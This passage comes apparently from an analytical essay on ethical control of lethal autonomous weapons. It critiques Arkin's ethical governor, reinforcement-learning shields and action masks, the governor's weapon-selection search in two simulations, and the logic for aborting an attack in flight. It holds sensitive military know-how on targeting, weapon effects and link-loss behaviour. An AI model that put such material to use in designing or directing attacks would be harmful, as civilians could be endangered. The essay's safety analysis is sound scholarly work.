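The condition on each behaviour is meant to make the whole robot lawful. Whether it does depends on the coordination function.

If coord selects one behaviour and passes its response on unchanged, the argument holds. The final command is then βᵢ(s) for some i, and no βᵢ(s) is in Uᵢ, so the command is lawful. However, the selected response must determine everything that affects where the weapon lands, including steering, and the gain must not alter that response. A gain of 2 would turn a lawful two-second burst of gunfire into a four-second burst that nobody had checked.

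The argument fails if coord blends responses. Suppose a drone's attack behaviour approves releasing an unguided bomb on a bearing towards an enemy truck 1,000 m ahead, while its avoidance behaviour turns the drone 5 degrees to the right to miss a power line. Both behaviours meet the condition, because the attack behaviour has proposed a lawful shot and the avoidance behaviour has proposed nothing lethal. But the drone releases the bomb on the new bearing, which moves the impact point about 1,000 × tan 5°, or 87 m, to the right, where the bomb could hit a school.

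Averaging can produce an unlawful shot even when every behaviour aims at a lawful target. If one behaviour aims at a truck on the left of a clinic and another aims at a truck on the right, the average aim point is the clinic. The set of lawful shots is not convex, meaning that a point between two lawful shots need not be lawful.

A designer could forbid blending during weapon release and have the drone either hold its bearing or cancel the shot. The designer could also have the final command checked after the behaviours are combined, which is what the governor does. A robot that blends its behaviours therefore needs something like a governor, even if every behaviour is perfect.

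Limits built into each behaviour can miss harm that results from a sequence of actions, even when the robot selects one behaviour at a time. A drone might destroy the bridge on the east side of a village and, an hour later, the bridge on the west side. Either strike might be lawful alone, but together they cut the villagers off from the only hospital. A behaviour that responds only to current stimuli has no record of the first strike, so it will assess the second as though the villagers could still leave by the east bridge. The deliberative layer could keep such a record, but part of the legal reasoning would then take place outside the behaviours.

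Arkin presented the method as unfinished. In a passage that Briggs reproduces, he wrote that "these initial design thoughts are just that: initial thoughts", and that fully formalising the method for general use would take more research. He nonetheless wrote in his final report to the Army that the project had completed all of its goals. That claim is fair given how the goals were worded, since they called for an ethical code inside a robot controller but did not mention this component.

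The 2009 tests of the governor provide no evidence about ethical behavioural control, or about how the two would work together. The group gave its simulated drone a controller that tried to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have something to block. This made sense for a demonstration of the governor, but the group noted that a deployed system would probably have ethical limits in its controller as well.

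### Action masks and shields

The idea of removing bad actions before software can choose them has since become common in reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The software tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Early in training it tries almost everything, including actions that would wreck a real machine.

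An action mask removes some options before the policy chooses, usually for efficiency. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes masks as a way to guide exploration by excluding actions that are irrelevant, unavailable or unsafe. A shield is specifically for safety. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a module that changes or rejects unsafe actions before they reach the environment, and cites a 2018 paper by Alshiekh and colleagues for the idea. The terms overlap, since a shield can work by masking.

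Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a pre-shield, which restricts the options before the policy chooses, from a post-shield, which replaces an unsafe choice afterwards. Ethical behavioural control is closer to a pre-shield, and the governor is closer to a post-shield. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the shield may change an action only if that action is not allowed, a condition that would also suit a governor.

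Pranger and Könighofer's shields use a mathematical model of the environment. For each state s and action a, their software calculates a risk:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′)

The sum runs over the states s′ that could come next, and P is the probability of each. The last term, m(s′), is the probability of reaching an unsafe state from s′ if the software makes the safest choices from then on. The shield allows an action if its risk is no greater than a limit δ. Suppose a turn has a 10% chance of putting a drone into a gust, where it has a 20% chance of crashing even with the best flying. If there is no other danger, the risk is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. A shield with δ = 0.05 allows the turn, and one with δ = 0.01 blocks it.

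When every action exceeds the limit, the shield allows the least unsafe ones. An aircraft needs this rule because it cannot stop in mid-air. A weapon can nearly always hold fire, so it is easier to shield than an aircraft in this respect.

To test the method, Pranger and Könighofer trained software to cross small grid worlds, with five runs for each setting. In one world the floor was slippery and the software could slide into lava. With a shield and δ set to 0.01 or 0.001, the software earned high rewards early in training and fell in only a few times. Without a shield, it eventually earned reasonable rewards but fell in throughout training. In the other world an opponent tried to catch the software. With a shield and δ = 0, the software soon learned to reach the goal and avoid capture, while the unshielded version never learned to escape reliably. These results support using shields during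 training, but the worlds are tiny, and the current method works only for small numbers of states.

The limit δ applies to each action separately, and m(s′) is calculated as if the policy will make the safest choices afterwards. But the policy can instead take another action with a 1% risk at each step. Over 100 such steps, the chance of at least one accident could reach 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, even though the shield allowed every action. This is the sequence problem again, and it disappears only if δ is zero.

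Rastgoftar (2026), in *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight*, uses a stricter mask for a simulated hypersonic aircraft. It removes actions that would break a hard limit immediately, and also actions that are safe now but lead to a state from which the aircraft must eventually break one. To find those states, the method divides the flight conditions into a grid and discards every cell in which no action keeps the aircraft within the remaining cells, repeating this until there are no more cells to discard. An aircraft that starts in one of the remaining cells can stay within its limits indefinitely, provided that the grid accurately represents the real aircraft.

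That proviso is the main weakness of shielding. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that existing methods typically assume knowledge of how the environment behaves, "a requirement that is seldom met in practice". Its method estimates a range of possible probabilities from samples and plans for the worst of them, so its guarantee holds with high confidence but not certainty. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, do without a complete model. Earlier shields of this kind looked only one or a few steps ahead. Theirs uses software trained to estimate whether a whole manoeuvre would finish safely. On simulated navigation tasks, training was considerably safer than with the step-by-step version, and performance was no worse. But a learned estimate can be wrong, and it does not give the kind of proof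 that made shields attractive.

Masks can also make software better at its task. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) includes a problem in which the law limits how often the software may switch something off. The mask allowed switching off only when predicted consumption was above a threshold. Without a mask, the software failed to learn an effective policy at any of the noise levels tested, even after a million training steps. So a limit does not have to reduce performance, although this mask was a rule of thumb for when to use the limited switch-offs and did not encode the law itself.

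Combat simulations already use masks to enforce the rules of the game. In the air combat tests in *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026), the software chooses at each step between a missile, a gun, a defensive measure and doing nothing, and a mask removes invalid requests. The best method destroyed its opponent in about 95% of easy episodes and 77% of hard ones, but these figures don't measure whether the targeting was lawful. The software sets the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle separately from the weapon choice, so a mask on the weapon alone would not prevent the 87-metre error with an unguided bomb.

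Designers still combine separate behaviours much as Arkin did. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) describes a simulated fighter in which a learned policy replaces only the engagement behaviour. Hand-written routines for collision avoidance, reacting to threats and flying in formation run unchanged. An engineer putting legal limits on the learned policy would have to check how its commands combine with those from the other behaviours.

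A learned policy raises a problem that Martins would have recognised, which is that it may never learn the rule it appears to follow. If a mask removes every unlawful shot throughout training, the policy is never penalised for proposing one, and it may propose them freely if the mask is later switched off. Rastgoftar cites work by Hou and colleagues on algorithms that teach software to avoid the masked actions itself, so that it still performs well without the mask. For a weapon, it would be sensible to use both the mask and this training.

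A shield that enforces the law of war would be much harder to build than one that keeps software away from lava in a grid world, because every lava tile is labelled and nothing on a battlefield reliably identifies a person who is trying to surrender. The shield also needs a model of how people will move. If the model covers the worst case, a civilian could always run into the blast area before the weapon lands, so with δ = 0 the shield would forbid almost every shot near a populated place. If the model uses probabilities, someone has to estimate them for frightened people in a war and then set δ above zero, which means deciding how much risk to accept that an approved shot will be unlawful.

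## The ethical governor: a last check before firing

The ethical governor checks the robot's final command, so it can catch an unlawful shot that results from combining lawful behaviours. Arkin's group designed it as a bottleneck that every lethal command must pass through to reach the weapon. The governor either blocks the command or determines which weapon the robot will use and where it will release it.

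Matthias objects that the name suggests the wrong kind of machine. Watt's governor was a feedback device that sensed the engine's speed and reduced the steam when it ran too fast. Matthias thinks the metaphor makes ethics look like correcting deviations from some reference action, which leaves out most of morality. This criticism applies to the name more than to the software, because the ethical governor checks a shot before the weapon fires and never measures the effect of its own decision. The feedback in Arkin's design comes from the ethical adaptor, which reacts to harm after a strike.

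### One shot through the prototype

The 2009 prototype controlled a simulated fixed-wing drone on a "hunter-killer" mission. The drone flew a set route and had authority to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two marked kill zones. It carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs.

In one simulation the drone finds an enemy convoy in the second kill zone. There is a hospital close by to the west, a heavily populated apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The controller proposes an attack, and the proposal goes through six parts of the governor:

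1. The evidence generator takes the proposed action, the sensor data, the mission map and any outside intelligence, and turns them into statements such as "the target is within a kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
2. The evidence blackboard stores these statements for the other parts to read. The software recomputes them on every cycle in which the controller proposes an action, so the governor does not rely on old evidence.
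3. The constraint marshaller fetches the active constraints from long-term and short-term memory.
4. The constraint interpreter, a small logic program written in Lisp, tests the constraints against the statements. Here it finds that the convoy breaches no prohibition, and that the mission rule "Enemy convoys must be engaged" applies.
5. The collateral damage estimator searches for a weapon and a release point that would destroy the convoy with a tolerable amount of harm to civilians.
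6. The lethality permitter is the gate between the controller and the actuators. It lets the attack go ahead with the weapon and release point that the estimator found.

If the governor finds a breach or no tolerable shot, the permitter removes the lethal part of the command and the drone resumes its route. The governor also reports which constraint caused the block to the planning layer, so that the planner or a human commander can try something else.

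### The algorithm in plain steps

The governor considers a shot only while three conditions hold: the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists, and an operator has accepted responsibility. It then works through these steps:

1. Check whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If not, do not fire.
2. Check the prohibitions. If the shot would breach any of them, do not fire. If the reason is that a target identified earlier has surrendered or is wounded, reclassify that person as a noncombatant and tell friendly forces to take a prisoner. Otherwise, report the problem, replan and continue the mission.
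3. Check the obligations. If none applies, do not fire, and continue the mission.
4. Search for the weapon and release point that best satisfy proportionality and double intention.
5. If the search finds a tolerable shot, fire. If it finds none, do not fire, and continue the mission.

The 2009 listing lacks the second half of step 5. A programmer who worked only from this main listing and took it literally could have built a weapon that fired even when the search found no acceptable shot. The version that Arkin and colleagues published in 2012 adds the missing branch. The prototype probably behaved correctly all along, because in the group's 2009 account of the search, the governor holds fire when no acceptable shot exists.

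The order of the steps matters legally because the governor applies the prohibitions before it weighs harm against military value, so a target's importance cannot override them. However, anything that no prohibition covers, such as an ordinary block of flats, is protected only by the weighing in step 4.

The algorithm also omits some duties that treaty law places on an attacker. It has no step for warning civilians, although the law requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect them unless circumstances do not permit it. A warning would be pointless before an attack on a moving convoy, but not before one on a bridge. When several targets would bring a similar military advantage, the attacker must also choose the one that endangers civilians least. The governor receives one proposed target at a time, so it cannot compare them. A designer could put both duties in the planning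 layer, but then the last check before firing would not cover them.

### How the governor chooses a weapon

The collateral damage estimator relies on a table of figures for each weapon. The group made up the numbers for the demonstration. Against a convoy of two to four vehicles they are:

| Weapon | Chance of destroying the convoy | Radius of harm to enemy soldiers | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of damage to buildings |
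|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The estimator starts with the most effective weapon on board and considers every release point from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards any point that would breach a prohibition. For each of the others it estimates the harm, and it keeps the point with the least. It then looks up whether that amount of harm is tolerable, given the military necessity level of the target:

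| Military necessity level | No civilian harm | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

If the harm is tolerable, the search ends. If it is too high, or if every release point would breach a prohibition, the estimator moves to the next most effective weapon and starts again. If no weapon passes, the governor blocks the attack.

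In the convoy simulation, the search ended with the GBU-12. The estimator rejected release points that would damage the hospital, which is prohibited, and points that would damage the apartment building, because the harm would be too great for a target of this importance. It then found a point from which the bomb would damage neither building but might kill the people in the taxi, and the governor approved the shot from there.

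The group presents this as a success, and in one sense it is, because proportionality does allow an attacker to accept some civilian deaths. But the search did not find the least harmful way to attack the convoy. Write H(w, r) for the expected harm from weapon w at release point r, and Hmax(n) for the harm tolerated at necessity level n. The estimator tries the weapons in order of effectiveness and stops at the first one for which

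minᵣ H(w, r) ≤ Hmax(n)

The estimator finds the release point that minimises harm for a given weapon, but it doesn't compare weapons. Once the bomb passes the test, it never calculates how much harm a Hellfire would have done.

By the group's figures, a Hellfire would have been far safer for the people in the taxi. Its radius of harm to civilians is 20 feet, against 2,000 feet for the bomb, so it endangers an area 10,000 times smaller. A single missile has only a 20% chance of destroying the convoy, but the drone had four. If their chances are independent, the four together have a 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, chance of destroying it. A commander might reasonably prefer the bomb's 90%, but the governor does not make that comparison and cannot evaluate several missiles as one attack.

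This is hard to reconcile with the principle of double intention, the algorithm's stated guide, which requires the attacker to work to reduce civilian deaths. It also fits poorly with treaty law, under which an attacker choosing weapons and methods must take all feasible precautions to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm. Because "feasible" leaves room for military considerations, the attacker does not always have to use the least harmful weapon, but must consider the alternatives.

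The military necessity level makes the problem worse. Suppose a bomb dropped from its best release point would kill three civilians, which counts as medium harm, and a Hellfire missile would kill none. At level 2 the estimator rejects the bomb and moves on to the missile, but at level 3 it accepts the bomb. Raising the target's importance by one level therefore leads to three civilian deaths, even though the missile was available in both cases.

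A better search would compare all the weapons together and choose the least harmful shot that meets a minimum chance of success. Without that minimum, it would choose the chain gun, which endangers almost nobody but has a 2% chance of working. Somebody would have to set the minimum, and that choice would strongly affect which shots qualify. At 50%, the four Hellfires qualify as a salvo but a single missile does not.

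The search also doesn't compare firing now with waiting for a better shot. If the convoy was moving and the taxi was not, the drone might have avoided the problem by waiting a minute. The estimator chooses among weapons, firing patterns and release points for an immediate attack. It can block that attack, and the controller can propose it again later.

The table of tolerated harm also has problems. The group called its values purely hypothetical, so there is little point in disputing individual cells, but the structure would carry over to a real system. Levels 3 and 4 have the same effect. At level 5 the table permits even high harm, so it no longer limits harm to civilians, whereas the legal test of excessive harm applies at every level. Only the search's preference for the least harmful release point would then protect the apartment building, though the hospital would still be protected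 by its prohibition.

Someone also has to assign the level of military necessity, and the group's own account of it is inconsistent. The military necessity of these small enemy units is "relatively low", or level 2, in the description of the mission, but "moderate" in the description of the convoy attack. If the likely deaths in the taxi count as low harm, the shot is permissible either way. But at level 3 the governor could also have accepted medium harm, and at level 1 it could not have dropped the bomb from that point. Because the level affects how many civilian deaths the governor will accept, a real system would need a written definition of each level and a record of who chose it.

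A designer must also define "harm". The estimate covers damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, friendly forces and enemy soldiers, so the designer must decide how much each of these counts. The designer must also decide whether to treat people indoors as protected when the building is undamaged. A hospital 600 feet from the impact would be outside the bomb's 500-foot radius of damage to buildings, so the shot would not breach a prohibition on damaging hospitals, but the patients would be inside the 2,000-foot radius of harm to civilians. For the group's shot to cause only low harm, either the hospital and the apartment building were more than 2,000 feet from the impact or the estimator treated undamaged walls as protection.

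### The gathering in the cemetery

In the other simulation the group described in detail, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in the first kill zone. The controller proposes an attack. The evidence generator records that the drone has identified the target, that the target is a gathering of troops in a kill zone, and that it is near a cultural landmark. The last statement triggers the prohibition on attacking near cultural property. The interpreter sends a suppression message, the permitter blocks the attack without the estimator running, and the governor reports the reason to the planning layer.

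Arkin and colleagues modelled the scene loosely on a real event. The scene closely resembles an incident in July 2006, when American forces in Afghanistan watched a large group of Taliban fighters through a drone's camera. According to CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*, the military considered bombing the group but decided not to after determining that the fighters were in a cemetery, probably burying men killed earlier that day. The official statement gave no reason for holding fire. NBC News reported that the rules of engagement barred attacks on cemeteries, and quoted an officer who had been "so excited" to find the group but then became frustrated.

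In the real case, the people involved wanted to attack but held back, apparently because of a rule. The governor would have done the same, which suggests that the rule was a sensible one to encode, but here the governor only matches human performance. The military also said that it had watched the group "over a significant period of time" before concluding where the fighters were and what they were doing, whereas the simulated drone had this information from the start.

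The group labelled the prohibition as law of war, but its source is less clear. Treaty law protects historic monuments, works of art and places of worship that form part of a people's cultural or spiritual heritage, and an ordinary graveyard does not obviously qualify. In 2006, NBC attributed the restraint to the rules of engagement. The difference matters because Arkin's design makes law-of-war rules much harder to change than mission rules.

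The prohibition also protects a place rather than the people in it. The governor recomputes its evidence whenever the controller proposes an attack, so it could have approved a shot at the mourners once they had walked far enough from the graves, if they were still in the kill zone. The 2006 decision had the same limit, since the military said only that it had chosen not to strike the group "at that specific location and time". The evidence in the simulation also does not include whether families were among the mourners, which would matter much more to most people than the status of the ground.

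In the two simulations, the prototype governor protected a graveyard more strictly than a hospital. It allowed the attack on the convoy close to a hospital as long as the bomb did not damage the building. It blocked the attack on the soldiers close to graves without checking whether a small weapon could have spared the cemetery. The difference comes from the wording of the conditions: one forbids attacks *near* cultural landmarks, while the other, as the governor applied it, forbids *damage* to medical facilities. Probably nobody intended this ranking, and an engineer reading each rule separately would be unlikely to notice it.

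### What two staged simulations can show

In his final report to the Army, Arkin says the simulations were meant to evaluate the "feasibility" of the governor. They serve that purpose by showing that the parts worked together, that a prohibition could stop an attack the controller had proposed, and that the search could find a release point that satisfied several rules at once.

The simulations test only a small part of the algorithm. A proposed shot can end in six ways: the target is too uncertain, the target has surrendered or is wounded, the shot would breach some other prohibition, no obligation applies, the search finds no tolerable shot, or the robot fires. In the cemetery simulation, the shot would have breached some other prohibition, and in the convoy simulation, the robot fired. Neither simulation tested how the algorithm handles surrender, which is among the hardest parts of the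 law to apply, or what happens when the search fails.

More importantly, the governor's case studies supply the relevant information as part of the scenario, as Dennis and Fisher (2018) point out in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*. In most of the systems they surveyed, researchers likewise provided the evidence or used very simple methods to gather it, and concentrated on the reasoning that followed. The simulations therefore tested whether the governor would hold fire when told that the target was in a cemetery, but not whether it would detect this itself.

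Two successes would be weak evidence of reliability even if the tests had been realistic. A system that failed three times in four would still pass two independent tests about 6% of the time. The designers also chose these tests to demonstrate particular features, rather than drawing missions at random.

Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) ran a broader simulated test in *REBAR*, a benchmark funded by DARPA. They put a quadrotor through 215 versions of a search for military targets such as a mobile radar, varying the direction of approach, how well hidden the target was, and how many civilians were present and how near. The drone was good at telling civilians from enemies and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets when bystanders were close, even in the easier versions, and the team concluded that it should not operate where civilians are likely to be present.

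That drone ran a simple search program, so the result is not evidence against governors. If anything, it suggests a separate check might be useful, since the drone could recognise bystanders but failed to take them into account. The same method would suit tests of a governor. Diller and colleagues score bystander safety separately from mission success, so a good score on one can't mask a bad score on the other. They can also replace the drone's camera-based detection with perfect labels or deliberately degraded ones. Testing a governor with both would separate mistakes in its reasoning from mistakes in its evidence. The 2009 simulations in effect used perfect labels.

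### The case for a separate module, and its price

A separate governor is easier to inspect than a check spread through the whole controller. Dennis and Fisher list the governor's ability to justify its decisions as one of its strengths. They also argue that dividing such a system into modules lets engineers verify the ethical reasoning separately from the accuracy of the evidence.

Because the prototype's interpreter uses propositional logic, 20 statements have only 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of true and false. A computer could try them all and list every case in which the interpreter would allow a shot, and a military lawyer could then look for cases where it shouldn't. This check would have a good chance of exposing the difference between the graveyard and the hospital. Nobody could check a soldier's judgement this way, or a large neural network that works directly from images.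 The search for a weapon is harder to check exhaustively, because release points and estimates of harm can take a huge range of values.

A separate module should also be reusable. Arkin told Robohub that the point of the architecture was to make the systems general and "not ad hoc". His group later built a version for health care, which monitors conversations between a caregiver and a patient with Parkinson's disease. The disease often takes away control of the face, so caregivers can miss what patients are feeling. The governor intervenes with words or gestures after cues such as raised voices. Dennis and Fisher describe it as having the same basic architecture but a rule-based system in place of the constraint reasoner, so the group reused the general design but had to replace the part that does the reasoning. More recently, *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision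 Control* (2026) applies the idea to robot arms, combining a continuous estimate of risk with a symbolic check of the rules.

Attaching the governor to somebody else's controller might be harder than the word "bolt-on" suggests. The prototype's controller outputs a proposed attack on a particular convoy, which the governor can check. A controller built from one large neural network might output only steering commands and a release signal, so the governor would have to determine what the drone was about to hit. The engineers would also have to make sure that every firing command passed through the governor, so that the controller could not bypass it.

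The main weakness of the design is that the governor evaluates each action separately. It keeps no running total, so if the table permits an attack expected to kill one civilian, it will permit ten such attacks in an afternoon. A designer could fairly defend this as a legal check, because the legal test of proportionality also applies to each attack. But a commander would still want to know that the ten attacks together were expected to kill ten civilians.

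In *Mechanical Conscience*, Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of governors in general. They say governors assess individual actions or short plans, not the whole course of a system's behaviour. They add that several machines can each act acceptably and still produce an unacceptable result together. For example, two drones might each bomb the same convoy in a way that would be tolerable on its own, but neither governor would count the harm from the other drone's bomb.

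Their alternative adds up violations over time and corrects the machine's actions to keep the total down. In its simplest form, the correction replaces the proposed action u₀ with the action u that minimises

‖u − u₀‖² + η · Ψ(u)

The first term measures how far the new action departs from the proposed one. Ψ is a weighted sum of the rule violations, and η sets how strongly they count. This is a doubtful replacement for firm prohibitions in a weapon, because if η is too small, the best-scoring action can still break a rule slightly. The simplest form also covers only the current step. Looking further ahead requires a model of what will happen next, the same requirement that makes shields difficult to use in war. A running total would be a useful addition to a governor, but the firm prohibitions should stay.

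The governor also depends on evidence from other parts of the system. It provides a second opinion by applying different rules to the proposed shot, but it uses the same sensors as the controller. If the perception system labels a wedding party as a gathering of troops, the controller will propose an attack and the governor will assess the target as troops too. Without an independent source of information, the governor can catch a shot that breaks the rules, but it can't detect that the target has been misidentified. The design allows for outside intelligence through the US military's data network, which might correct the error, but in 2009 the group had yet to decide how the governor would combine that intelligence with its own information.

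## Calling off an attack already under way

The governor finishes its check before the weapon leaves the aircraft, but the situation at the target can change before impact. A bomb dropped from 3,000 metres takes about 25 seconds to fall. A loitering munition, a drone that circles until it has a target and then crashes into it, can stay in the air much longer. In the convoy simulation, a school bus could have pulled up behind the taxi after the governor approved the bomb.

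Article 57(2)(b) of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the attack would be disproportionate. The ban on attacking people who have surrendered or are badly wounded also continues after launch. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Red Cross's study of customary law lists a similar but softer duty, to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend such an attack, as binding on every state.

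Arkin recognised in his 2007 report that a robot would have to keep monitoring the target during an attack to comply. The 2009 governor does this only between shots. It can withhold a second missile, but its algorithm has no step that sends a command to a weapon in flight. This omission matters because the simulated drone carried GBU-12 bombs, which steer towards a laser spot. A human crew can move the laser to an empty field while the bomb is falling.

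When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty binds only those with the authority and "practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. This is reasonable for a gunner whose shell has left the barrel. The designer of an autonomous weapon, however, decides whether anyone can stop its attack, and if the designer left out an abort function, the duty would bind nobody. The duty to take feasible precautions when choosing weapons limits this loophole. If a suitable recallable missile is available, a commander would need a good reason to fire one that nobody can recall.

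### Six reasons to stop

A designer would have to cover at least these changes:

| Change | What the machine measures | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target surrenders or is wounded | Posture, movement, dropped weapons, hostile acts | Is the person now *hors de combat*? | Withhold further shots; divert a weapon in flight |
| Civilians appear | People who will be within the radius of harm at impact | Is the expected harm above the tolerated amount? | Divert, or wait for them to leave |
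| Certainty falls | λ, recalculated from each new image | Is λ below τ? | Hold fire and investigate; divert if already released |
| Time or area limit passes | Clock, position, predicted impact point | Has time run out, or is the impact point outside the zone? | Return, or self-destruct |
| Radio link drops | Time since the last valid message | Is the gap longer than the limit? | Return, circle or continue |
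| Fault occurs | Self-tests, agreement between sensors | Has a critical test failed? | Disarm the warhead; return if possible |

Surrender is even harder to detect during an attack than before one. A camera in the nose of a missile may have a clear view of a person for only a few seconds, and the person may not know that the missile is coming and so has no reason to signal surrender. Checking for surrender is more useful between shots, when a drone can observe the survivors of the first strike before it fires again.

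For civilians, the machine can repeat the governor's comparison with a new estimate of harm and cancel the attack if H(t) > Hmax(n), where H(t) is the harm expected at time t and Hmax(n) is the harm tolerated at military necessity level n. One civilian walking into view does not necessarily trigger the legal duty to cancel, because the expected harm must be excessive relative to the military advantage. That advantage can also change during the attack. If another aircraft destroys the convoy first, a second bomb brings almost no advantage, and even one expected civilian death becomes excessive. A machine that updates its count of civilians but keeps the necessity level set before take-off would not detect this change.

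The certainty test is stricter than the law. If τ is 0.95 and λ falls from 0.96 to 0.94, the machine stops, even though it has hardly "become apparent" that the target is a civilian. This margin is sensible because proof of a mistake would often come too late.

Limits on time and area are the easiest to check because they do not depend on recognising anyone. The area test should use the predicted impact point, since a drone can be inside its zone while its missile is heading out of it. The test must also allow for navigation error. Suppose jamming cuts off satellite navigation when the predicted impact point is 300 metres inside the boundary, and the position error then grows by 2 metres a second. After 150 seconds the error reaches 300 metres, so the weapon could hit outside the zone and should abort the attack.

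Designers disagree most about what a weapon should do when it loses its link to its operator. An enemy with a cheap jammer can defeat a weapon that always breaks off, but nobody can call off one that continues. Recent weapons tend to continue. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes how the quadcopters that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025 could adjust their flight path after losing the pilot's signal. Operators had selected the targets on their screens.

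A compromise would be to give each approval an expiry time that depends on the target. A bomber parked on a military airfield will probably still be a lawful target in two minutes, so the weapon could finish the attack without a link. Approval to attack a truck on a public road might expire after five seconds.

A fault is hard to handle because it may be in the software that is supposed to call off the attack. Engineers often handle this with a watchdog timer, a separate circuit that shuts a machine down unless the main program sends it a signal at regular intervals. On a weapon, the circuit could keep the warhead armed only while "continue" signals arrive, so the warhead would be disarmed if the program crashed.

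Before release, the machine can simply hold fire, but after release every way of stopping the attack carries some danger, because the weapon or its fragments will come down somewhere. A diverted missile needs an empty place to land, which planners should choose before launch, and a missile that destroys itself above a crowd drops fragments on the people below. The machine therefore has to compare the expected harm of continuing with that of each way of stopping. Continuing will occasionally be the least harmful option, but the machine must not aim at a target that has become unlawful.

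### Eight seconds to spare

Suppose a missile is 20 seconds from impact when a civilian car turns into the target's street. (All the times in this example are invented.) The machine needs 3 seconds to detect the car, 1 second to decide and 8 seconds to steer the missile to an empty field. The time to spare is:

20 − (3 + 1 + 8) = 8 seconds

The missile passes its last point for diversion 8 seconds before impact, and after that no rule about diversion can help. If the car turns into the street 10 seconds before impact, the machine detects it with 7 seconds left and decides with 6 left, which is 2 seconds too late. Because detection and decision together take 4 seconds, the machine cannot respond in time to anything that happens in the last 12 seconds.

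Firing from further away does not shorten the final period in which it is too late to call off the attack. If a missile needs 12 seconds to respond to a change, a 60-second flight leaves 48 seconds after responding to a change at launch, but a change in the last 12 seconds still comes too late. More can also change during a 60-second flight than a 20-second one. Designers therefore have to reduce the 12 seconds. The machine could track people before they enter the danger area, and divert when it predicts that they will. Self-destruction can serve as a backup. If it takes 1 second instead of the 8 needed to divert, the machine can respond to changes up to 5 seconds before impact, provided that the explosion would not hurt the people it is meant to spare.

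Human supervisors face the same time limit. If a remote operator needs 6 seconds to decide instead of 1, the time to spare falls from 8 seconds to 3. If the operator needs 10, the whole process takes 21 seconds, too long to save even someone who appeared at the start of the 20-second flight. A supervisor with an abort button may therefore have no real control over a short attack. A machine can react faster, which is a fair argument for automating the halt even when a person selects the weapon's targets.

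### Stopping without flickering

A machine that compares λ with a single threshold, τ, will switch back and forth between "go" and "stop" when the readings are close to τ, because image noise, smoke or a slight change of angle is enough to push a reading across it. A weapon may need only one moment of "go" to fire. Suppose the machine should hold fire, but noise gives each reading a 10% chance of exceeding τ. If the readings are independent, the chance of at least one false "go" in 20 readings is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Successive images usually share some errors, so the real figure would differ, but repeated checks give a doubtful target many chances to be wrongly cleared for attack.

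Engineers solve a similar problem in thermostats with hysteresis, which means using separate levels for switching off and switching on. A weapon could stop when λ falls below 0.95 and resume only when it reaches 0.98. Another solution is a latch, a stop that stays on until somebody resets it. The three methods respond differently to the same invented readings:

| Second | λ | Single threshold (0.95) | Separate levels (0.95 and 0.98) | Latch |
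|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | Go | Go | Go |
| 2 | 0.94 | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| 3 | 0.96 | Go | Stop | Stop |
| 4 | 0.94 | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| 5 | 0.97 | Go | Stop | Stop |
| 6 | 0.99 | Go | Go | Stop |

The extra margin has to go above τ. If a designer kept τ at 0.95 for resuming and set the stop level at 0.90, the flickering would also disappear, but the weapon could continue an attack at 0.91 certainty, below the level planners had required.

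Separate levels reduce false starts but don't eliminate them. If noise carries 1% of readings above the resume level, there is about an 18% chance of a false start in 20 independent readings. Requiring several high readings in a row, or a minimum wait such as 30 seconds without a civilian in the area, would reduce that chance further. Requiring several low readings before a stop is much riskier, because the delay adds to the 3 seconds for detection and leaves less time to divert.

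A latch is safer for people on the ground but calls off more attacks. If noise has a 1% chance of causing a false stop in each second of a one-minute approach, a latch will end about 45% of lawful attacks. An enemy who learns what sets it off could also trigger it deliberately, perhaps with a dummy dressed as a civilian.

The best choice depends on the trigger. Separate levels suit a certainty value that goes up and down. A latch suits a fault, because the fault may remain even when its symptoms stop. It also suits surrender, because a prisoner who lowers his arms from tiredness has not rejoined the fight. A person would then have to decide whether to lift the stop, which raises the problem of operator overrides. The choice matters little for many missiles, because they lack the fuel or time to turn back after diverting.

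### What weapons in service do

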